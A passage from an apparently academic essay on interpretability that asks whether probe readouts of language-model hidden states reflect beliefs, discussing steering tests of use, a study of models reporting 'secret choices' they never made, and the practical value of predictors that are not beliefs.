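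Use, the last condition, requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends an umbrella because it represents umbrellas as keeping people dry. Pushing that representation towards "false" should change the recommendation. The intervention has to affect more than the model's verdict on the statement itself. Zhang and colleagues' steering moved δ only slightly, and even a large effect wouldn't have shown use, because δ measures the verdict. A better test would patch the model to favour "odd" and then ask whether the total can be split into two equal whole numbers. If the model uses the representation, it should answer no. Majumdar and colleagues' vision-language models failed a test of this kind. Steering changed their answers about what a character had seen but hardly affected their advice.

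### Whether asking creates the answer

To measure δ, the researcher adds the text of a verdict, which is a way of asking the model a question. The preference could arise while the model processes that text rather than exist beforehand.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how this can mislead. Shkolnikov gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same text, so the model was in the same state, and no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. When asked later, the models still named a choice, and their answers were spread over the ten options. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating such a later report as evidence of an earlier choice.

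The models could keep an existing choice. When the prompt said that the secret choice was number 8, they later gave 8 about 99.9% of the probability. When they had sampled an option and it stayed in the text, they later preferred it in about 99% of cases. Their answers changed across repeated questions only when there had been no choice, so the questions themselves can produce apparent changes of mind.

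This worry applies only partly to δ. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, different questions and different written sums put the model in different states, so δ can depend on those differences. The worry is also weaker because their readout uses a hidden state from before the researcher adds the verdict text, and that state predicts which answer the added text will bring out. But the state could predict the answer by containing only the inputs to the comparison, such as the two sums, even if the model doesn't compare them until it has to answer. Early δ is therefore best understood as a disposition, meaning the answer the model would favour if it had to stop now. To show that the model had already made the comparison, researchers would need to intervene on the earlier state and test predictions that differ for the sums and the verdict.

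### Predictors that aren't beliefs

Most of these conditions don't matter to someone who only wants to predict the model's answer. A readout that does this reliably can save tokens or alert a reviewer, even if the model never uses the direction the readout measures and that direction doesn't represent a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards are also partly practical. They want uniformity because it would let people decode a model's beliefs in subjects where nobody knows the right answer. They accept that people could trust some AI systems without examining their internals, for example if the systems reliably estimated their own uncertainty. Anyone who applies a readout to a new subject, with no finished answers to compare, is relying on uniformity. Correcting an answer by editing the state requires evidence that the model uses that state.
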